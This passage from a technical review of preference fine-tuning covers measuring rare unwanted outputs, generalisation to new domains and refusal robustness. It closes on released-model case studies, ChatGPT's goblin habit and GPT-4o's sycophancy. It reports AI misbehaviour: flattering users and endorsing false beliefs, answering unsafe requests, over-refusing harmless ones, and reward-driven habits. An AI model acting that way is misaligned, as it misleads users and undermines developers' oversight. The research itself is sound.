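Having people review the flagged outputs solves most of this problem. If they remove every false alarm, the number of samples needed per model drops to about 8,700, with roughly 200 flagged outputs to read in total. Review does not recover unwanted outputs that the judge failed to flag, and reading a random selection of unflagged outputs would rarely find one. A better way to account for them is to test the judge on a separate collection of known unwanted outputs and divide the measured rate by the share it flags.

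The same judge can have different error rates on the two models. Fine-tuning might teach the model to put a warning before a dangerous answer, and the judge might then mistake the answer for a refusal. The measured rate of unwanted outputs could then fall even though the true rate stayed the same or rose. The collection of known unwanted outputs used to test the judge should therefore include some in the fine-tuned model's style.

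Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if a reward model scored it below −5 in one experiment and below −7 in the other. They chose these strict thresholds after reading examples, because looser ones would have included many outputs that were just nonsensical or irrelevant. Their counts therefore miss some bad outputs, which matters less for comparing methods than for estimating the absolute rate.

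### Rates too low for plain sampling

Ruling out a rate of unwanted outputs above one in a million would take about three million samples, none of them unwanted. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce that number. The method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version and samples from that version. It then weights each unwanted output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an output that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of an output.

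The paper reports that its method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it can estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. If the same saving applies at that rate, the 500 samples replace at most 10,000 plain ones, which would contain one harmful output on average, so the estimate is still rough. It can also be far too low if the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harm that the real model produces.

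For still rarer events, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested importance sampling and statistical extrapolation on a simpler problem, predicting how often a small model would rank one particular token first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. The paper also finds that an existing extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events. These methods are promising for research, but a release decision should not yet depend on them alone.

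### Stopping, going back or releasing

| Decision | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Unwanted outputs are clearly more common than in the reference model | Evidence that the loss can improve during such a rise; judgement on how large a rise to accept |
| Stop the run | Top-ten entropy turns down, or the ten tokens' total probability keeps falling | Evidence from one 2024 study; judgement on the threshold |
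| Continue despite a fall in chosen log-probability | Sampled behaviour is stable or improving | Evidence from the filtered refusal experiment and from Shi and colleagues |
| Keep an earlier checkpoint | It produces fewer unwanted outputs at similar quality | Evidence that later checkpoints can be worse; judgement on the trade between safety and quality |
| Release | The upper confidence limit on the unwanted rate is below a ceiling fixed before training, and a test with enough power finds no rise | Statistics for the limit and the test; judgement on the ceiling |

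Validation loss is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge 500 answers from checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. In the four-pass experiment on Reddit posts, DPO's summaries also got worse at each successive measurement.

Choosing an earlier checkpoint may hide unwanted behaviour without removing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that began to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow task, which is a different process from preference training. Under system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for a version trained on secure code. When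 DeepSeek-V3.1 was prompted to be evil, the early-stopped model's rate was 45%, much closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. An earlier checkpoint therefore needs the same adversarial tests as the final one.

Choosing among many checkpoints can also make the chosen one seem safer than it is. If ten checkpoints all have a true unwanted rate of 0.1%, each has about a 5% chance of producing no unwanted output in 3,000 samples. If those chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten produces none. The developer should therefore test the selected checkpoint again on fresh prompts before release.

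The ceiling depends on the harm and the number of users. For a product that generates 10 million outputs a day, a bound of 0.1% allows 10,000 unwanted ones. That may be acceptable for clumsy phrasing, but not for instructions that could help someone injure people. When the ceiling is too low to verify by sampling, the developer has to rely on other safeguards, such as output filters, and on audits of live traffic after release.

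## Testing on unfamiliar prompts and outputs

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for two different failures of preference fine-tuning. In the first, probability moves to outputs that no preference pair covered, which can happen even on the training prompts. In the second, good behaviour learned on familiar prompts doesn't carry over to new kinds of prompts. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests about cybercrime may still answer requests about violence. Sampling outputs on familiar prompts can reveal the first failure but not the second.

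### Why DPO leaves unseen outputs free

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It proves that PPO's best solutions, given a reward model trained on the preference pairs, also minimise the DPO loss. But DPO has extra solutions, and some of them favour outputs that raters never saw.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. Raters preferred A to B and never saw U.

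| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | U (unseen) | DPO loss, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Model 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.589 |
| Model 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.589 |

Both trained models make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, even though Model 2 writes U nine times out of ten. Reinforcement learning would produce Model 2 only if the reward model scored U 0.30 above A, a larger gap than the 0.22 between A and B. This could happen because a reward model trained on narrow data may overrate outputs it has never seen. The paper calls narrow coverage the root cause of such errors. But PPO at least scores U if the model samples it, while DPO never scores it.

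Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, make a related argument from gradients. (This is not the group that developed RePULSe.) In the notation of the one-pair formulas, if $y_o$ is an output outside the data and $g_o$ is its gradient, a small DPO step changes its log-probability by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_o, g_w\rangle - \langle g_o, g_l\rangle\right)$$

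Zhao and colleagues point to the case where the first inner product is positive and the second negative, so that both pushes make the unseen output more likely. The formula shows that the first only has to be larger than the second. With inner products of 3 and 1, the push against the rejected output lowers $y_o$ by one unit, but the push towards the chosen output raises it by three.

*Rethinking DPO* looked for this shift in Qwen 0.5B by tracking the logarithm of the chosen and rejected outputs' combined probability. It fell steadily under DPO and stayed high under BDPO, so outputs outside the pairs must have gained probability under DPO. The paper infers that outputs similar to the pair lost probability along with it, but it didn't measure them, and the pair alone has too little probability to affect what the model writes.

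### Coverage and the guarantee for PEPO

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the outputs that a trained model might write. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure it for a model $\pi$ with a coefficient that grows as coverage gets worse:

$$K(\pi) = \sum_x \nu(x) \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

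Here $\nu(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the outputs in the dataset came from. If A makes up 50% of that distribution and U makes up 1%, a model that always writes A has a coefficient of 1/0.5 = 2, and one that always writes U has a coefficient of 100.

A single-policy guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the good model that the developer hopes to match, which could be 2 in this example. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, which depends on the largest coefficient of any possible model, here at least 100. For real text, that largest coefficient is extremely large, because almost any particular passage has a negligible chance of appearing in the dataset.

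Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for their own method, PEPO, which trains several models and trusts an output only if all of them do:

1. It splits the pairs into equal subsets and trains a separate set of LoRA adapters on each, with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss.
2. For each output, it takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale.
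3. It rescales these values so that they sum to one, and generates text from the result.

The following example leaves out the correction.

| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Third model | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Lowest value | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| PEPO | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The first model would write U 60% of the time, and an average of the three would write it 22% of the time. PEPO reduces this to 5%. The method relies on the models making different mistakes. If all three overrated U, the lowest value would be high too. This is a real possibility because they start from the same reference model and learn from similar data.

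The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, PEPO falls short of any comparison model $\pi^\star$ by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K(\pi^\star)\, e^{R}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{Y}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $R$ the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of prompts and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of possible outputs. The shortfall is in average reward minus the KL penalty, and the expression leaves out some smaller factors. Four times as much data halves the bound.

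This guarantee is only theoretical for language models. The proof treats every output as a separate item in a finite list, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ outputs of 50 tokens, which makes the bound far too large to be useful. The theorem would also require more than 3,700 models, but the experiments used two or three. The theorem assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it doesn't cover the second kind of failure. Like online reinforcement learning, it concerns average reward, so it does little to rule out rare dangerous outputs.

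In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best checkpoint, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons when the starting model was Llama-3-8B and 87.2% when it was Mistral-7B. DPO with an SFT term, a simpler method, won 69.7% and 72.4%. It has its own single-policy guarantee, but only if the developer knows roughly what distribution the outputs came from. Developers don't know this when other companies' models wrote the outputs. PEPO doesn't produce a single trained model, so the developer has to run all of its models to generate text and can't easily train the result further.

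### Refusals under unfamiliar conditions

Zhao and colleagues identified a second weakness of DPO in training models to refuse. Its push towards the refusal weakens as the margin between the refusal and the dangerous answer grows, so the model may learn to make the refusal more likely than the dangerous answer without making it very likely.

Their method, DOOR, has separate terms for the two outputs. With the refusal as $y_w$ and the dangerous answer as $y_l$, the loss on a pair is

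$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT, which keeps its full strength throughout training. The second depends on the dangerous answer's own probability and grows if that answer becomes more likely than it was in the reference model. DOOR can therefore penalize both of the outcomes that DPO cannot distinguish. With the paper's setting of $\beta$ = 0.5, the loss rises from 52.8 at the start to 54.1 in outcome A and 60.0 in outcome B. The method also trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through an unsafe answer. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing.

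The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests that Llama-3-8B answered in four adversarial tests. One test resembled the training data, two used HarmBench, a benchmark not drawn from the training data, and one used multi-turn conversations.

| Training | Closest to training | HarmBench, first test | HarmBench, second test | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
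| SFT on refusals | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |

Models trained with DOOR refused more reliably than those trained with DPO in all four tests, but the comparison with SFT is little evidence that DPO generalises especially badly. SFT was far better than DPO only in the test closest to training, and the two were about equal on HarmBench. None of the methods helped much in longer conversations, which the training data did not include.

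Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate on these requests rose from 40.9% to 45.6% after DPO. The rate was 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR.

### Carrying a preference to a new domain

The most direct evidence on new kinds of prompt comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on human preferences in one domain, the source, and tested them in another, the target. They used three pairs of domains:

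- summaries of informal Reddit posts, then summaries of news articles
- answers from a Reddit forum on engineering, then answers from one on cooking
- requests about cybercrime, then requests about violence and physical harm

The experiments started from two base models with no previous fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and compared SFT with five preference methods: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. ORPO combines SFT and a preference term in one loss and needs no reference model.

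GPT-5-nano judged whether each model-written summary or forum answer was better than a human-written one. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, for models trained only on Reddit summaries. The gap is the source score minus the target score.

| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 4.1 |
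| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | −1.0 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO specialise too much in the source domain, while GRPO avoids this. The gaps between Llama's Reddit and news scores fit that conclusion, but the scores suggest that DPO did better than the gaps imply. Llama already had a gap of 29 points before fine-tuning. DPO raised its score by 44.9 points on Reddit posts and 42.1 on news articles, so nearly all the improvement carried over. DPO also scored within two points of both reinforcement learning methods on news articles. Its gap is large mainly because it did well on Reddit posts, and PPO's gap is negative because PPO did badly on them.

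The OLMo results don't fit the conclusion either. With source data alone, DPO's gap was smaller than GRPO's. When SFT on news articles preceded DPO, the gap was 30.6 points, but the model still won 60.4% of comparisons on news. A developer should therefore look first at the target score, then at the gap, and compare both with the model's scores before training.

The study's summary results agree with Kirk and colleagues' 2024 finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better than SFT. On news articles, PPO and GRPO beat SFT by more than 22 points with Llama and by about 3 with OLMo. Preference training often improved transfer here, so it doesn't generally damage it.

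### Cooking questions and unsafe requests

Karouzos and colleagues read Llama's answers after DPO on engineering answers and found that it often treated cooking questions as engineering problems. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, it wrote at length about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. The win rates did not show this problem, since Llama won 60.7% of comparisons on engineering and 61.5% on cooking.

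The preference carried over to cooking, but so did a style that didn't belong there, much as one style spread across ChatGPT's settings. The first judge had no instructions to penalise that style. With a second judge that did, the model's score on cooking fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. A judge given no information about the new domain can miss this kind of failure.

For unsafe requests, the score was the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Llama began at 38.4% on cybercrime and 32.9% on violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs raised these scores to only 43.9% and 39.5%. The low violence score is weak evidence of poor transfer, because the model had hardly learned to answer safely on cybercrime, the source domain, either. One likely reason is that raters marked which answer in each pair was safer, so a chosen answer could still be unsafe.

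Where training on cybercrime worked better, the improvement carried over to violence. With OLMo and no SFT stage, KTO scored 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, and DPO scored 55.2% and 58.1%. A low target score can thus mean either that the model never learned the intended behavior or that the behavior didn't transfer, and developers need the source score to tell which.

### Pseudo-labelling and the loss of variety

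When a developer has prompts from the target domain but no human preferences for them, a stronger model can supply preference labels instead. Karouzos and colleagues tested a form of this pseudo-labelling in which a larger teacher model answered each target prompt. The teacher's answer became the chosen output, and the dataset's original answer became the rejected one.

Training on a teacher model's answers to prompts from the target domain was usually the most effective approach. On news summaries, Llama's win rate reached 78.5% with DPO, 83.0% with KTO and 83.4% with SFT alone. To check whether the teacher's quality explained the gain, the researchers also had it write answers for the Reddit posts. DPO on those answers reached only 62.9% on news, so most of the benefit came from training on the target domain. A tenth of the synthetic data worked almost as well as all of it.

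Most methods with pseudo-labels had safety scores above 95% on violence, but DPO made OLMo less safe. SFT on the teacher's answers had brought OLMo to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. DPO on the synthetic pairs then lowered these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%, so the share of flagged answers on violence rose from about 4% to 37%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop with the same model. The result resembles the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues found. Likelihood displacement may explain it, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't report the log-probabilities needed to check.

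Pseudo-labelling also made the outputs much less varied. For each of 500 prompts, the researchers sampled 16 summaries from Llama and measured how much they differed in meaning.

| Training | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit data | 0.46 |
| ORPO on Reddit data | 0.32 |
| DPO on Reddit data | 0.24 |
| GRPO with pseudo-labels | 0.25 |
| PPO with pseudo-labels | 0.22 |
| Offline methods with pseudo-labels | 0.07–0.08 |

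The trained models learned the teacher's writing style as well as its judgement. Their summaries of articles about food, a Greek island and football all opened with "The article discusses" and continued in much the same way. This template appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries, about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's, and about 0.2% of those by human writers. The judge scored summaries one at a time, and each was fluent by itself, so the model received high scores. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that PPO and GRPO kept more variety because they train on the model's own samples and penalise drift from the reference model.

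Low variety may be acceptable in a news summariser but probably isn't in a writing assistant. It also makes repeated samples for the same prompt less informative, so a tester should add prompts rather than draw more samples from each one.

### Ranking unfamiliar pairs

Some studies of generalisation test whether a model can rank two given outputs rather than what it writes. DPO allows this because $\beta\,\Delta(y)$, called the implicit reward, acts as a score for each output.

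Implicit rewards rank new pairs well when the pairs are of the same kind as the training data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves for a simplified setting that the share of wrongly ranked new pairs stays close to zero even when many training labels are wrong. The result requires enough data and a clear separation between the two kinds of example, and it doesn't cover pairs from a different domain.

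A separate reward model seems to do better than a DPO-trained model on unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reaches this conclusion, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also describes weaker generalisation as the trade-off for DPO's simplicity. The difference matters most when a developer uses a DPO-trained model to label new pairs, because its ranking errors then enter the next round of training. The difference is a weaker guide to the quality of the text the model writes. In the summary experiment, Llama wrote almost equally good news summaries after DPO and after reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

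Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, try to make DPO's rankings hold up in unfamiliar conditions. They distinguish three ways in which use can differ from training: the mix of user groups changes, the prompts within a group change, or people's preferences change. TPO prepares for each with a separate mechanism. It gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, makes small changes to the internal representation of each prompt in whatever direction increases the loss, and assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels could be wrong. With $m = \beta[M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}]$, the last of these changes the loss on a pair to

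$$-\log \sigma(m) + \rho \max(0, m)$$

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss stops decreasing as the margin widens once $m$ reaches $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.05$, that value is 2.9, which corresponds to a change of 29 units in the margin when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Jian and Yang compared DPO and TPO on pairs built from a dataset of emotional texts. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and altered the rule that decided which output was better. Under all three changes together, Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly after DPO and 85.3% after TPO. Both methods scored about 87% on familiar data. TPO's advantage is modest, and replacing words with synonyms is a much milder change than moving from Reddit posts to news.

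TPO doesn't address unseen outputs, because it keeps the two outputs in each pair fixed and, like DPO, constrains only the margin between them.

### Designing a transfer test

To check whether good behaviour carries over, a developer can leave one whole kind of prompt out of preference training and test on it afterwards. Removing a random selection of prompts would not do, because the rest would still include similar ones. The experiments above suggest several further precautions:

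- **Test the model from before preference training on both domains.** Otherwise a gap that already existed, like Llama's 29 points on summaries, looks like damage from training.
- **Tell the judge what a good answer looks like in the new domain.** People who know the domain should also read some of the answers.
- **Look at several outputs for the same prompt, and at outputs for unrelated prompts side by side.** A repeated template is hard to see in one output at a time.
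- **Include harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.** A model can score well on safety by refusing too much.
- **Sort the outputs by type and look for types that appear in none of the pairs.** This checks for the first failure on the new prompts as well.

One transfer test is also weak evidence about other domains. Karouzos and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction between each pair of domains, used only English data, and often got different results with the two base models.

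### Whether one failure causes the other

These studies don't establish a link between the two failures, although a model might behave less predictably on untested prompts if DPO moves probability to unrated outputs. Karouzos and colleagues measured transfer but not the probabilities of unseen outputs. Barla and colleagues judged the quality of answers, and Jian and Yang counted correctly ranked pairs.

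Zhao and colleagues come closest to connecting probabilities with robustness, because they measured both. Models that assigned more probability to the words of a refusal after the start of an unsafe answer also refused more reliably. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a correlation. The models also differed in their losses, so something else about the training could explain both results.

They also found that DPO left the words of a refusal less likely than in the original model, yet the DPO models answered fewer unsafe requests than the original in most of the tests. The probabilities are averages over the first 100 tokens, while a refusal may depend on the first few, so both results can be right. Still, they show that the average probability of good outputs can fall without making behaviour worse under unfamiliar conditions.

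Each failure can also occur without the other. The model that answered cooking questions like an engineer had applied what it learned too widely, which can happen without a shift towards unseen outputs. In the filtered refusal experiment, the chosen refusals lost probability, but the model still refused more often on prompts outside its training data. When the failures occur together, a third factor, such as training for too long, could cause both.

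Researchers could separate these possibilities by training models on the same pairs and varying only how much probability moves to unseen outputs, for instance by changing $\lambda$ in BDPO. They would then choose models that perform equally well on familiar prompts and compare them on a new domain, with several random seeds for each setting. If the models whose training moved more probability to unseen outputs did consistently worse there, that would be evidence of a causal link. Repeating the experiment with a second loss that controls the shift differently would help rule out a side effect of BDPO itself.

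## Unwanted habits found in released models

Training on judgements of quality has made unwanted outputs more common in widely used products. In the best-documented public cases, described below, this happened because the training signal itself scored an unwanted trait highly, not because of likelihood displacement. Two of the cases come from ChatGPT, where OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and one comes from OLMo 2, an open model trained with DPO.

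### Goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025 ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often in its metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly after it launched GPT-5.1 that November. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its responses asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but it investigated again when the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

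Most of the mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT. An overall average can hide a rise like that. If Nerdy had started at the same rate as the rest of ChatGPT and then risen 78-fold, the average across all responses would not quite have tripled.

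Playful instructions could account for some of this. To see whether training also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

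This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. Suppose the rate goes from 1% to 3% with the instructions and from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. Both rates have tripled, so both log-probabilities have risen by about 1.1. We would expect similar proportional increases if training changed parameters that both kinds of prompt share, much as training on one DPO pair can affect another. OpenAI also concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

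### How reused outputs spread a habit

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words, so the model produces those words more often. Developers then use some of its outputs as SFT examples, and the next model produces the words even more readily.

An unwanted habit can grow quickly even if each round of training looks harmless. Suppose 1% of outputs mention a goblin, and selection for high scores keeps those outputs twice as often as the rest. About 2% of the selected outputs then mention goblins. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its training data does, and developers repeat the selection, the rate reaches 7.5% after three rounds and 24% after five.

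OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reported that users noticed this line before the company explained it. The instruction hides the habit without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it.

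The comparison of reward scores is good evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged creature words. The evidence for the loop is weaker, because OpenAI found the words in the SFT data but does not report retraining a model without them. The account comes entirely from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has the data to check it.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Goblins are mostly a nuisance, but the same kind of error can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users when the facts don't warrant it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

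In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

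Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score it 0.5 lower. With weights of 0.6 on the main reward and 0.4 on the ratings, the frank answer leads by 0.04. If another change makes both weights 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training starts to favor flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none that it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, considered trusting its metrics over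 its testers the company's biggest mistake.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in *Science* that illustrates this problem. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Validating advice made participants less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they trusted the validating assistants more and preferred them.

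OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

Some developers now publish such measurements. Anthropic's automated audit, which Wu and colleagues also describe, ran about 4,000 investigations per model and scored sycophancy from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. These scores can be used to compare the two models, but they don't measure how often either gives sycophantic answers in ordinary use.

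### When a reward amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Their argument starts from the exact solution that the DPO derivation also uses, in which training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agreed with the false belief before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ its average over all the others. The share after training is

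$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. When the penalty $\beta$ is large, training changes the model only a little, and the result depends on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this constant.) When $\beta$ is small, training changes the model more, and a few very high scores can decide the result.

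Suppose every correction scores 1, while answers that agree with the user score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the rest of the time. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3, so judging by the averages, training should make them less common. If 20% of answers agreed before training, the share does fall to 17% at $\beta$ = 2, but it rises to 21% at $\beta$ = 1 and to 58% at $\beta$ = 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring of several ordinary answers produced more agreement as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it produced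 less. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most prompts, and whether a product becomes more sycophantic depends partly on the mix of questions it receives.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that quantity is positive. This is the smallest change that keeps agreement at its earlier level. They did not test the remedy in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

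### Whether human raters are to blame

Evidence is mixed on whether such a reward comes from raters who like answers that agree with them. Across 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found significantly more emotional validation and indirect language in preferred responses than in rejected ones. It found no difference in how often the responses accepted the user's framing or suggested indirect action.

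Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with the user is often right. They used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more minus the share in which it agreed less. The choices in HH-RLHF come from crowdworkers, those in Chatbot Arena from users voting on a public website, and those in Community Alignment from people in five countries.

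| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well but fits Chatbot Arena badly, since voters there favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. The table is consistent with an earlier conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias would be worst when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as in Chatbot Arena, although the datasets differ in many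 other ways. A weak preference in the data can still grow in training, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test with these datasets.

The researchers did test automated judges. Starting from 3,602 values such as empathy and supportiveness, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for each, without any mention of sycophancy. Some of these instructions rewarded agreement outright. Those for "social harmony", for example, favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong.

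For each value, they then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO twice, once with a judge that emphasised the value and once with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second kind. This 3-point gap, up from 0.3 points at step 10, is modest given that the values were chosen to produce one, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the mechanism is the same as the one behind the goblins. A developer rewards a pleasant quality, but the judge's scores for that quality also reward something the developer doesn't want.

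### Mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2

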